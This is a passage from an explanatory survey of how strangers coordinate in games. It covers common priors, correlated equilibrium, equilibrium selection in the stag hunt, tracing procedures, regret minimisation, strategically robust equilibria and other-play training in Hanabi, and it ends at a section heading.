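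One of their examples shows why mutual knowledge of the conjectures is not enough for equilibrium. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, in which she wins if their coins show the same side and he wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take a safe 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should take the safe option. But Matt's information leads him to think the coins will match with probability 3/4, which makes the bet worth 2.25. He still thinks each coin on its own is equally likely to show heads or tails, as Rowena and Colin do. All three know one another's conjectures, their rationality is common knowledge and they have a common prior, yet their conjectures do not form an equilibrium.

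These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by luck. Knowledge of each other's conjectures is the condition strangers are least likely to meet. In the two-lever game, Ann may be certain that Bob will pull lever 1 while he is certain that she will pull lever 2. If she knew his conjecture, she would know that he was about to pull lever 2 and would change her mind. But she can't work out what he expects from the game and his rationality alone.

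Aumann and Brandenburger think that people sometimes know what others expect. In their example, a car salesman relies on statistics about how customers bargain, and a buyer who has seen those statistics knows what he expects of her. She can know this because someone has studied how customers like her bargain. Two agents that meet for the first time on an unfamiliar problem have no such statistics.

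Even knowing each other's conjectures would not guarantee that the players match. If Ann and Bob each think the other is equally likely to pull either lever, and both know this, they meet every condition of the two-player theorem. Their conjectures form an equilibrium, but they still fail to match half the time.

### Correlated equilibrium and the common prior

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) gave a different argument from rationality to equilibrium, which doesn't require players to know each other's conjectures. It leads to correlated equilibrium, a broader concept than Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a combination of actions is drawn at random from a known distribution, and each player privately receives their own part as a suggestion. No player can gain by ignoring the suggestion if the others follow theirs.

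Aumann illustrates the idea with the game of chicken, which resembles two cars meeting at a narrow passage. If both give way, each gets 6. If only one does, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, they crash and both get 0. Suppose chance picks each of the three outcomes other than the crash with probability 1/3, and each player hears only their own suggested move. A player who hears "give way" knows the other is equally likely to have heard either suggestion, so giving way earns an average of 4 and going earns 3.5. A player who hears "go" knows the other will give way, so going earns 7 and giving way earns 6. Both therefore follow the suggestions and average 5. In the Nash equilibrium where both players randomise independently, they average about 4.67.

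In general, let p(j, k) be the probability that chance suggests action j to player 1 and k to player 2, and let h(j, k) be player 1's payoff. Player 1 has no reason to replace j with another action q if

Σₖ p(j, k) [h(j, k) − h(q, k)] ≥ 0.

The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if this holds for every j and q, and the matching condition holds for player 2.

Aumann's theorem treats the players' choices as part of the uncertain state of the world, as an outside observer would, and doesn't require anyone to suggest actions to them. Each player has some private information and chooses the best action given that information. If all players start from a common prior and are rational in every possible state, the joint distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. This follows because a player's action is at least as good as any alternative in each state of their information,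 and averaging over those states gives the inequality above.

This restricts play in the lever game, but only modestly. With two equal levers, a player who pulls lever 1 must think the partner at least as likely to pull lever 1 as lever 2, and the same holds for lever 2. Under a common prior, the players therefore match at least half the time on average. With nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9, the same reasoning gives a minimum expected score of about 0.10. Every expected score from there up to 1 is possible, but the higher scores require something that links the players' choices, such as a signal both can see, like a shared random seed.

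Without the common prior, even the minimum no longer holds. Brandenburger and Dekel showed that common knowledge of rationality then implies only that players choose rationalizable strategies. Aumann gives an example of a zero-sum game whose optimal strategies give one player 1 and the other −1. If the players have different priors, both can rationally expect to win 3. Similarly, Ann and Bob can each be certain of a match in the lever game and still score 0.

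Aumann defends the common prior by pointing out that people ask experts about probabilities but not about their own tastes. He argues that two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. But strangers have not had the same information, and there may never have been a time when they did. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023) distinguishes two readings of his model. If the model only describes the players' present beliefs about each other, the earlier stage at which they shared a prior has no meaning, and neither does the common prior assumption. If the earlier stage is real, players must have held beliefs at that stage about their own future actions, which is not a standard Bayesian idea.

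Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, tried to rescue the common prior assumption by characterising two local versions of it for situations with no earlier stage. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, doubted the assumption and so were dissatisfied with this approach to justifying Nash equilibrium. Their objection seems right for agents with no shared history, because a common prior about each other's choices is a large part of what those agents would need to coordinate. Assuming one therefore comes close to assuming that they can already coordinate.

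### Why zero-sum games are easier

Equilibria are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games because every such game has a value v, the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. Suppose the game has two equilibria, and player 1 uses a strategy from the first while player 2 uses one from the second. Player 1's strategy guarantees at least v and player 2's strategy holds player 1 to at most v, so player 1 gets exactly v on average. Neither player can gain by switching strategies, because the other's strategy still enforces its bound, so this pair is also an equilibrium.

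A cautious player in a zero-sum game therefore doesn't need to predict the opponent. Whether a rational player *should* be cautious is less obvious, since a player who spots a weakness in an opponent may do better by exploiting it. The usual justification is that the players know each other to be rational and know each other's beliefs, as Aumann and Brandenburger require. In July 2026, Brandl and Brandt justified caution without assuming that knowledge.

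They consider any rule that marks some of each player's actions as plausible, both in the full game and in every smaller game that results from removing actions. They impose two conditions:

- Rationality: all of a player's plausible actions are best responses to a single belief about the opponent.
- Inheritance: if some implausible actions are removed, the plausible ones remain plausible.

They prove that in almost all zero-sum games (the "generic" ones, whose payoffs have no special coincidences), only one rule satisfies both conditions. It marks exactly the actions that players use in the game's unique Nash equilibrium.

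In outline, if we remove Bob's implausible actions, Ann's plausible actions are still plausible by inheritance. By rationality, they are all best responses to one belief about Bob, which now covers only his plausible actions. Removing Ann's implausible actions instead gives a belief about Ann in the same way. Each belief covers only best responses to the other, so together they are a Nash equilibrium. A generic zero-sum game has only one Nash equilibrium, so the beliefs must be that equilibrium.

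One of their examples shows what inheritance rules out. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each number is the amount player 2 pays player 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 4 | −2 |

If each player thinks the opponent is equally likely to take either action, it is rational for player 1 to choose row 1 and player 2 to choose column 2. But if row 2 is ruled out as implausible, player 2 switches to column 1 to lose 1 rather than 2. This contradicts the original judgment that column 2 was plausible, so the rule fails. In the equilibrium, each player randomises between both actions, so all four actions are plausible.

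The result depends largely on the rationality condition's requirement that all plausible actions rest on the same belief. If each could rest on a different belief, the two conditions would allow everything rationalizable. The result identifies which actions players might use but not how often they use them, and it covers only two players. Brandl and Brandt's interpretation also still relies on a shared assumption, a mutual understanding that plausible actions stay plausible.

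The two conditions make sense for any two-player game, but outside zero-sum games several rules may satisfy them, or none. In the coordination game where the matches have payoffs of 2 and 1, three rules do. One marks only the better action as plausible for both players, another only the worse action, and the third both actions. Brandl and Brandt call the choice among these rules a matter of convention.

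No rule works for the larger game that contains the matrix with top, middle and bottom. Its fourth row pays Ann 4, 1 and 3 and pays Bob 1, 3 and 0. Without that row, deletion leads to top and left. If that row replaces bottom, deletion leads to middle and centre. By inheritance, left and centre must both be plausible for Bob when Ann has only top and middle. But any belief that makes him indifferent between left and centre makes right better than either, so no single belief can support both. The full game has a unique Nash equilibrium, so uniqueness in the full game does not guarantee that a rule works. In generic zero-sum games, the answers stay consistent because every smaller game also has a unique equilibrium.

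### What has to be added

Coordination requires much less than knowing the partner's conjecture. With two equal levers, Ann and Bob only have to each think the other is slightly more likely to pull, say, the left one. But rationality gives them no reason to expect the same lever.

Bernheim regarded this as a matter of psychology. He argued that an equilibrium can attract everyone's expectations only if everyone recognises that it does, which is harder when there are several equilibria. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) proposes symmetric reasoning as an alternative to the common prior, meaning that players expect others to draw the same conclusions from the same facts. The case for the 0.9 lever relies on symmetric reasoning, so it works only if the partner reasons the same way.

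Theorists have proposed several other additions. The tracing procedure takes players from a shared starting belief to a particular equilibrium, and in level-k models, people reason only a few steps ahead. Players who meet repeatedly can also learn from earlier rounds, although Bernheim points out that a repeated game is itself a larger game in which they choose strategies without knowing each other's. All of these approaches need an initial belief about how the partner thinks, which common knowledge of rationality does not determine.

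## Choosing a belief about a partner, or acting without one

An agent predicting a stranger can start from a prior, the probabilities it gives to the partner's possible strategies before play. If it knows nothing about the partner, a uniform prior seems natural. In the lever game, this means the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to the partner pulling each of the ten levers, so a lever that pays 1 has an expected payoff of 0.10 and the odd lever has one of 0.09. The agent therefore pulls one of the nine levers that pay 1. If both agents reason this way and choose among the nine at random, they match with probability 1/9.

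The uniform prior is also wrong about a partner that starts from the same prior, because that partner never pulls the odd lever. Correcting the probabilities to 0 for the odd lever and 1/9 for each of the others only makes the other nine look better. The odd lever becomes the best response once its probability exceeds about 11%, which is only about one percentage point more than the uniform prior gives it. Two agents that each gave it 12% and spread the rest evenly would both pull it and score 0.9.

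### Equal probability for options that look alike

In *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025) use a more careful rule, the symmetry principle, which gives equal probability to symmetric outcomes. Two levers are symmetric if swapping their names leaves every payoff unchanged. The nine levers that pay 1 are symmetric with one another, but the odd lever is not symmetric with any of them. The principle therefore gives each of the nine the same probability and does not determine the odd lever's probability.

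A uniform prior over all ten levers needs a further assumption, the principle of indifference, which gives options equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how the agent lists the options. The odd lever gets 10% if the agent lists ten levers, but 50% if it lists two kinds, ordinary and odd. In the second case the odd lever is the best choice, with an expected payoff of 0.45 against 0.06 for any other.

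*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) cites an objection by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that the principle of indifference does not distinguish symmetry based on evidence from symmetry based on ignorance. An agent has evidence that the nine levers are symmetric if it knows that its partner cannot tell them apart either. If the agent instead meets a robot that may swerve left or right, and knows nothing about the robot's habits, a 50% probability for each side describes the agent's ignorance, and the robot may come from a factory where every machine swerves right.

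Even a well-founded symmetric belief is more useful in some games than in others. Lee and colleagues study players who choose among identical resources and want to avoid crowded ones. With ten resources, two such players who choose at random will pick different ones nine times in ten. But if two players want to pick the same lever out of ten identical ones, choosing at random succeeds only one time in ten.

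Lee and colleagues also give an example from Aumann in which symmetric ignorance helps everyone. Two players can talk to each other and agree on one of two equally good plans. A third player cannot hear them, gives each plan a probability of one half, and picks an action that works fairly well with both. All three then earn 2, compared with 1 in the only equilibrium without communication. If the third player knew the plan, that player could earn 3 at the others' expense.

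If everyone follows the symmetry principle in such games, everyone has the same prior. The principle therefore supplies the common prior that is otherwise hard to justify for strangers, but only where all the options are symmetric. In the lever game, two agents can both follow the principle and still disagree about the one probability that matters.

### The stag hunt

Most games give players some reason to favour one option, but the reasons can conflict. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag, which they can only catch together, or hare, which each can catch alone.

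| | Bob: stag | Bob: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ann: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, as is both hunting hare. If Ann thinks Bob will hunt stag with probability p, her expected payoff is 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so she should hunt stag only if p is above 3/4. With a uniform prior, her expected payoff from stag is 2, so she hunts hare. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines the general version for any number of players, in which the safe choice has a fixed payoff and the risky choice's payoff rises with the number of players who choose it.

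John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), used two criteria to choose between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every player, as stag is here. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses, where each loss is what a player gives up by being the only one to leave. A player who leaves the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, while a player who leaves the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 3. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. In symmetric games with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is always the best response to a uniform prior.

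Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first. Hunting stag is risky only because the partner might not do the same. If a theory of rational play tells both hunters to choose stag, and both know this, the risk disappears. They saw no reason for rational players to settle for an outcome that is worse for both.

This argument is harder to defend in Robert Aumann's version of the game. Each player gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. Even if Ann plans to hunt hare, she wants Bob to hunt stag, because that raises her payoff from 7 to 8. She would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever her plans were, so Bob learns nothing from her promise. Stag is his best response only if he thinks the probability that she will hunt stag is above 7/8.

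Harsanyi later gave up payoff dominance. His *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from this how likely each equilibrium is, and selects the most likely one. A separate rule about what is best for the players together doesn't fit naturally into a theory built from individual incentives, and common knowledge of rationality doesn't imply such a rule.

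Both positions are reasonable, depending on whether two designers can adopt the same theory. If they can, payoff dominance is the better choice because it earns each agent 4. An agent that can't count on its partner having adopted it needs to be at least 75% confident that its partner will hunt stag before risking it too. People are hard to predict with either criterion. In an experiment described in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, only half of the subjects chose the strategy belonging to an equilibrium that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

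### From a prior to an equilibrium

Best responses to a prior may not fit together, even when both players start from the same one. Harsanyi's tracing procedure, published in 1975 and built into the theory with Selten, adjusts them gradually until they do. In its simplest form, player i's payoff from strategy s is

(1 − t) uᵢ(s, p₋ᵢ) + t uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the player's payoff in the original game, p₋ᵢ is the prior about the other players, and x₋ᵢ is what they actually do. At t = 0, each player responds only to the prior. At t = 1, everyone plays the original game. The procedure follows a path of equilibria as t goes from 0 to 1 and selects the one at the end.

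In the stag hunt, a uniform prior makes both players start with hare, which remains an equilibrium throughout the procedure. If the prior gives stag a probability of 80%, they start with stag and keep choosing it. The procedure changes the players' initial choices only when those choices conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob both start from a uniform prior and earn 9 and 1, respectively, if both choose A, 4 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ.

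1. At t = 0, A is worth 4.5 to Ann and B is worth 2, so she chooses A. For Bob, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1.5, so he chooses B.
2. As t rises, the other player's actual choice counts for more, and holding out for a favourite becomes less attractive.
3. Ann gives way at t ≈ 0.38, when A and B are equally good for her. Bob would have held out until t = 0.5.
4. Both now choose B, which remains an equilibrium up to t = 1.

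Risk dominance also selects B, since the products of the losses are 9 × 1 = 9 for A and 4 × 3 = 12 for B. But a small change in the method reverses the result. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, give each player the payoff

λ × (expected payoff in the game) + Σⱼ log xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the probability with which the player chooses action j. At λ = 0, only the logarithms count, and everyone chooses uniformly. As λ grows, the game's payoffs take over. For two players who earn something only if they match, Dong and Zhang proved that this path leads to the option with the largest sum of the square roots of the players' payoffs, provided that one option has the largest sum. That sum is √9 + √1 = 4 for A and √4 + √3 ≈ 3.73 for B, so this version selects A. The square-root rule does not hold in general for three or more players.

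Ann and Bob could therefore both start from complete uncertainty, trace a path to an equilibrium, and still fail to match because they used different formulas. They also need the same starting point. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) starts its tracing from a game in which each player earns 1 for their first action, whatever the other does. This is convenient for studying the computation, but strangers may not label the same action "first".

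Tracing from a uniform prior doesn't solve the lever game. The nine levers that pay 1 tie at the start, and if the procedure treats them alike, each player ends up choosing among them at random, which scores 0.11 on average. Dong and Zhang's theorem doesn't apply, because no single lever is best. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory is more useful here, because it combines a ban on using labels with payoff dominance, and together these favour the odd lever.

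Researchers still use these methods. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses standard software to implement a version of Harsanyi and Selten's selection procedure that can trace from a uniform prior. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) extends tracing to games with several players and several moves. Treutlein and colleagues consider Harsanyi and Selten's solution infeasible to compute for the large games in which AI researchers train agents.

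### Planning for the worst

An agent may decide that it can't defend any prior and instead pick the strategy with the best worst case, called a maximin or security strategy. In the stag hunt, this means hunting hare, which guarantees 3. If the partner hunts stag, the agent gets 1 less than it would have by joining in, but the partner gets 0 instead of 4. The partner who was willing to cooperate therefore loses more from the agent's caution than the agent does.

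In the lever game, any single lever could earn nothing, so a maximin agent has to randomise. It pulls the odd lever with probability 0.11 and each of the others with probability just under 0.10. This earns an average of about 0.10 whatever the partner does, even if the partner always pulls the odd lever and the agent could have earned 0.9 by doing the same.

Maximin ignores everything the agent knows about its partner. Models of ambiguity aversion keep some of that knowledge by using a set of plausible probabilities instead of a single one. Formenti illustrates this with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black has a probability below 1/3, and the second implies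 the same for yellow. But black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3, so no single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. Formenti regards such choices as defensible, at least when the stakes are high, because both preferred bets have known odds.

In the model Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, an agent has a set C of probability distributions and gives each action f the value

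min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

which is its expected payoff under the least favourable distribution in the set. Suppose Ann thinks Bob's probability of hunting stag is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.95. The value of stag is then 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, so she hunts hare. If she used the midpoint of 0.825 instead, stag would be worth 3.3. When Bob's true probability is 0.9, her caution costs her an average of 0.6.

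Several economists, including James Dow, Sérgio Werlang and Massimo Marinacci, have defined equilibria for players with ambiguous beliefs about one another. Marinacci points out that those beliefs come from factors outside the game's description, such as past experience and cultural norms. Strangers may share little of either, so a designer still has to choose which distributions to include in the set, and two designers may choose differently. A wider set gives more protection but brings play closer to maximin.

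Formenti adds the concern of misspecification, the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. A partner may follow a strategy that the agent's designer never imagined. In one family of models, the agent also considers distributions outside the set but gives them less weight the further they are from it. This guards against more surprises than a fixed set does, but the agent gives up more when its partner is reliable.

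### Minimising regret

Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, propose a different kind of caution. The regret of an action, given what the partner does, is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff the player could have had. A player looks at the largest regret each action could cause and picks the action for which it is smallest. Halpern and Pass then repeat the process, considering only actions that survived the previous round. (Researchers also use regret to judge learning agents, where it accumulates over many rounds.)

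Their main example is the traveller's dilemma. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage and asks each of them to name an amount from $2 to $100. If they name the same amount, both receive it. Otherwise, the traveller who named the lower amount receives that amount plus a reward of p, and the other receives the lower amount minus a penalty of p. If p is $2, naming $99 against $100 earns $101, so each traveller wants to go just below the other. The only equilibrium is for both to name $2.

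Regret minimisation gives a very different answer:

1. Naming anything from $96 to $100 risks a regret of at most $3. Someone who names $100 when the partner names $50, for example, gets $48 but could have had $51 by naming $49. Naming less than $96 risks more, because the partner might name $100 and the best reply to that earns $101.
2. Suppose both travellers now consider only $96 to $100. The table gives the regret for each combination.

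| Amount named | Partner: 96 | Partner: 97 | Partner: 98 | Partner: 99 | Partner: 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only $97 limits the largest regret to $2, so both travellers name it. When Becker, Carter and Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies, 33 of the 45 who submitted a single amount named $95 or more, and only three named $2. An entry of $97 did best against the whole field, averaging $85.09, while $2 averaged $3.92. Regret minimisation also predicts that people will name lower amounts as the penalty p rises, which fits the results of other experiments.

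A traveller who was sure the other would name $97 would do better naming $96, so it is not an equilibrium for both to name $97. Halpern and Pass justify the choice of $97 by ranking the player's beliefs in order of importance. The player's first priority is to minimise regret whatever the partner does. The player considers the possibility that the partner also minimises regret only to break ties. This suits an agent that knows little about its partner and isn't sure how carefully the partner reasons.

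Minimising regret works less well when the agents need to match. In the stag hunt, hunting stag risks a regret of 3 and hunting hare risks a regret of only 1, so both players hunt hare. Halpern and Pass show that in symmetric coordination games with two players and two actions, minimising regret always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the lever game, every lever risks a regret of 1, because the partner might pull a different lever that is worth 1, so minimising regret doesn't rule out any lever. If the agents may randomise, each pulls the odd lever only about 1% of the time, and the pair scores about 0.11 on average.

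Repeating regret minimization can make the outcome worse. In one of Halpern and Pass's games, two players earn 2ᵏ each if both choose action k, but a player who chooses an action one step above the partner's takes a loss. The highest remaining action always has the largest regret, so each round removes it until only the lowest is left. With 20 actions, the players earn 2 each when they could have earned more than a million.

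### Guarding against small surprises

The strategically robust equilibrium lies between trusting a prediction completely and ignoring it. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, call a set of strategies p̄ a strategically robust equilibrium with robustness level ε if, for every player i,

p̄ᵢ maximises over pᵢ: min over σ in B_ε(p̄₋ᵢ) of Uᵢ(pᵢ, σ).

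Uᵢ is the player's expected payoff, and B_ε(p̄₋ᵢ) contains all the other players' strategies within distance ε of their equilibrium strategies. Each player chooses the strategy that maximises their worst-case expected payoff over this set. At ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and when ε is large enough to allow any behaviour, it is maximin. The distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one strategy into another. If all actions are equally far apart, an ε of 0.1 allows the partner to move up to 10% of the probability to other actions.

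Lanzetti and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists under the same conditions as a Nash equilibrium and is no harder to find under the standard classification of computational problems. They illustrate it with a driverless car approaching a father and daughter at the roadside. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross.

| Robustness level ε | Strategically robust equilibria |
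|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Maintain and wait; stop and cross; one with random choices |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross; one with random choices |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Decelerate and wait |
| 0.66 and above | Stop and wait |

Slowing down while the family waits is never a Nash equilibrium, because if the family were certain to wait, the car would do better to keep its speed. But slowing down loses the car only a little when they do wait, and it is better on average even if only 3% of pedestrians cross. At the highest robustness levels, the car stops and the family waits, so neither moves.

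Some robustness can help both players. Suppose two people can each pay 0.4 to provide something worth 1 to each of them, and one contribution is enough. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each contributes with probability 0.6 and gets an average payoff of 0.60. At ε = 0.2, each guards against a partner who contributes 20 percentage points less often. Both then contribute with probability 0.8, and their average payoff rises to 0.64. Each contributes more in case the other contributes less than expected, which also benefits the other. Lanzetti and colleagues found that robustness raised both players' payoffs in several other games too.

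The stag hunt is different, because the protective action there is to give up the stag and hunt hare. Hunting stag together remains a robust equilibrium up to ε = 0.25, and above that only the hare equilibrium remains. Hunting hare is a robust equilibrium at every ε, so two strangers can't use robustness at a moderate ε to predict which of the two to expect. In the lever game, too, matching on any of the ten levers is still an equilibrium at ε = 0.1. Robustness protects players against small departures from an equilibrium they both expect, but strangers may expect different ones.

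Other work extends the idea to larger and longer games. *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) covers large populations, in which one player hardly affects the total. *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers games that unfold over time and gives each player an imaginary adversary. A penalty sets how much harm the adversary can do. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) proves that an equilibrium of the game with adversaries included gives a robust equilibrium of the original game.

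Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, use a similar adversary to train AI agents. Each agent values a strategy xᵢ at

min over p of Uᵢ(xᵢ, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, x₋ᵢ),

where KL measures how far the imagined behaviour p departs from what the partners actually do, and a higher τ makes departures cheaper for the adversary. With τ at 1, an agent that gives its partner a 90% chance of hunting stag values stag at about 2.15, well below the 3 from hare, although stag pays 3.6 on average. Such an agent would pass up a partner who is quite likely to cooperate.

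Qu and colleagues show that risk aversion can have the opposite effect when agents have an incentive to leave the work to others. In one example, two robots push an object, and each is penalized for its own effort. Without risk aversion, they supply two-thirds of the force needed. A risk-averse robot plans for a partner that pushes less, so it pushes harder. This raises both robots' payoffs until the penalty for the extra effort outweighs its benefit.

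In a version of Overcooked that penalized movement, all 30 ordinary training runs produced a cook that avoided moving and relied on its partner. Risk-averse agents shared the work and did better with unfamiliar partners. In a game where two chasers had to catch a runner, the risk-averse agents did slightly worse with their training partners but much better with new ones.

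## Choosing strategies that do not depend on labels

Robustness to departures from a shared plan is little help to strangers who have no such plan. Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues introduced along with zero-shot coordination, selects the strategy that scores best when the partner may have labelled everything differently.

### How other-play works

The method starts from the symmetries of a problem, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach the middle of a grid. If someone flips the map top to bottom and swaps the commands "up" and "down", the robot has the same task. In the lever game, the symmetries are the reshufflings of the nine levers that give a reward of 1.

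A symmetry φ turns each strategy into an equivalent one. If π₂ is "pull lever 4" and φ swaps levers 4 and 7, then φ(π₂) is "pull lever 7". Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward of two agents that train together. Other-play maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where E is the average over all symmetries, each equally likely. The agent therefore prepares for every relabelled version of its training partner.

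By this measure, pulling lever 4 scores only 1/9, as does any other way of choosing among the nine. No symmetry moves the odd lever, so pulling it still scores 0.9, and other-play selects it.

The formula relabels only one agent, but relabelling both at random gives the same average. Relabelling both agents in the same way doesn't change their reward (both pulling lever 4 is worth as much as both pulling lever 7), so only the difference between the two relabellings matters, and it is equally likely to be any symmetry. The other-play score is therefore the average reward two designers would get if they trained the same strategies and each numbered the problem at random. Hu and colleagues concluded that no learning rule does better for designers without shared labels, and that neither designer gains by abandoning other-play while the other keeps it. Their proof assumes that the best strategy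 is unique apart from relabelling, which is false in some games.

In practice, other-play needs only a small change to self-play:

1. At the start of each practice game, the training program draws a random symmetry for each agent separately.
2. Each agent sees the game through its own relabelling, and the program translates its actions back.
3. Both agents learn from the shared reward as usual.

An agent that starts to favour lever 4 finds that its partner's lever 4 is usually a different one, so the habit earns little.

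Without this kind of training, an agent may use labels even when it doesn't need them. Hayler and colleagues gave language models a game with eleven actions, numbered 0 to 10. The pair earns the full reward of 1 if both choose the same number from 2 to 10, or if the second player chooses 0 and the first chooses 0 or 1. DeepSeek V3.2 dismissed 0 and 1 as risky and chose 6 for both players because it is halfway between 2 and 10. Yet the second player's action 0 is the only one that earns the full reward against two different actions, so the players could have found it under any numbering.

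### Results in Hanabi

The rules of Hanabi are the same for all five colours, so the 120 ways of rearranging the colours are all symmetries. Ranks are not interchangeable, because players have to play a 1 before a 2. Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading method for training Hanabi agents by self-play. They also tested this combination with an extra task in which agents predict whether each of their cards is playable, discardable or unknown. For each method they trained twelve agents, using four network designs and three random seeds.

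| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely worsened the agents' play with their own partners and greatly improved their play with others. The prediction task alone improved play with others slightly more, even though it doesn't involve swapping colours, so arbitrary colour conventions were only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards.

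Other-play discourages conventions that single out a colour. For example, one SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-play doesn't discourage a convention in which a hint of *any* colour means "play your fifth card", since this treats all colours alike. One of the other-play agents learned this convention and was the worst partner for the agent with the best cross-play score in its group. The smallest networks coordinated almost perfectly with one another, and incompatible strategies appeared as the networks became more complex.

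Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play bot. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot, and the other-play bot's team did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

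The study is small, but the difference is large. The result also suggests that cross-play scores are a limited guide to how well a bot will play with people, because the self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

### Two plans that need no labels

Treutlein and colleagues found a game in which other-play leaves more than one strategy tied for best. In the two-stage lever game, two agents each choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees which lever the other pulled.

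Neither lever stands out at first, so the agents choose at random and average 0 in the first round. If their choices match, the lever they both pulled is now distinguishable from the other. They can use this difference by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever.

- Half the time, the agents match in the first round. They then match again for certain and earn 1.
- Half the time, they miss. Each has seen the other pull the opposite lever, and nothing indicates which of them should move, so they choose at random and average 0.

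Each plan is therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If one agent plans to repeat and the other to switch, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and the pair averages ½ × (−1) = −0.5.

| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats after a match | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Agent switches after a match | −0.5 | 0.5 |

This is the two-lever problem with plans instead of levers. Other-play gives both plans the same score, so an algorithm that learns each plan half the time averages 0 with strangers. Bhaskar's *Breaking the Symmetry* (1997) had already made the same point about rational players, who do no better by choosing between the two plans at random than by ignoring the first round.

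The value of 0.5 depends on the agents themselves being interchangeable. If both knew which of them was "agent 1", they could agree that agent 1 moves after a miss. Hu and colleagues' definition covers only actions, observations and states, so Treutlein and colleagues extended it to include swapping the agents. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics likewise argue that deciding which strategies are symmetric requires also deciding which players are.

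With ten levers instead of two, the tie disappears. After a match, "switch" could mean any of nine other levers, so repeating is the only plan that works. This works only if each relabelling stays fixed for the whole game. But in Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, a symmetry can reshuffle the levers separately for every situation a player might face, so the players can't coordinate on the lever they have just matched on. Treutlein and colleagues show that they would then choose at random in both rounds. They would average −1.6, compared with −0.7 under other-play. Useful coordination is lost when a theory recognises too many symmetries, but arbitrary choices remain if it recognises too few.

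### Breaking the tie

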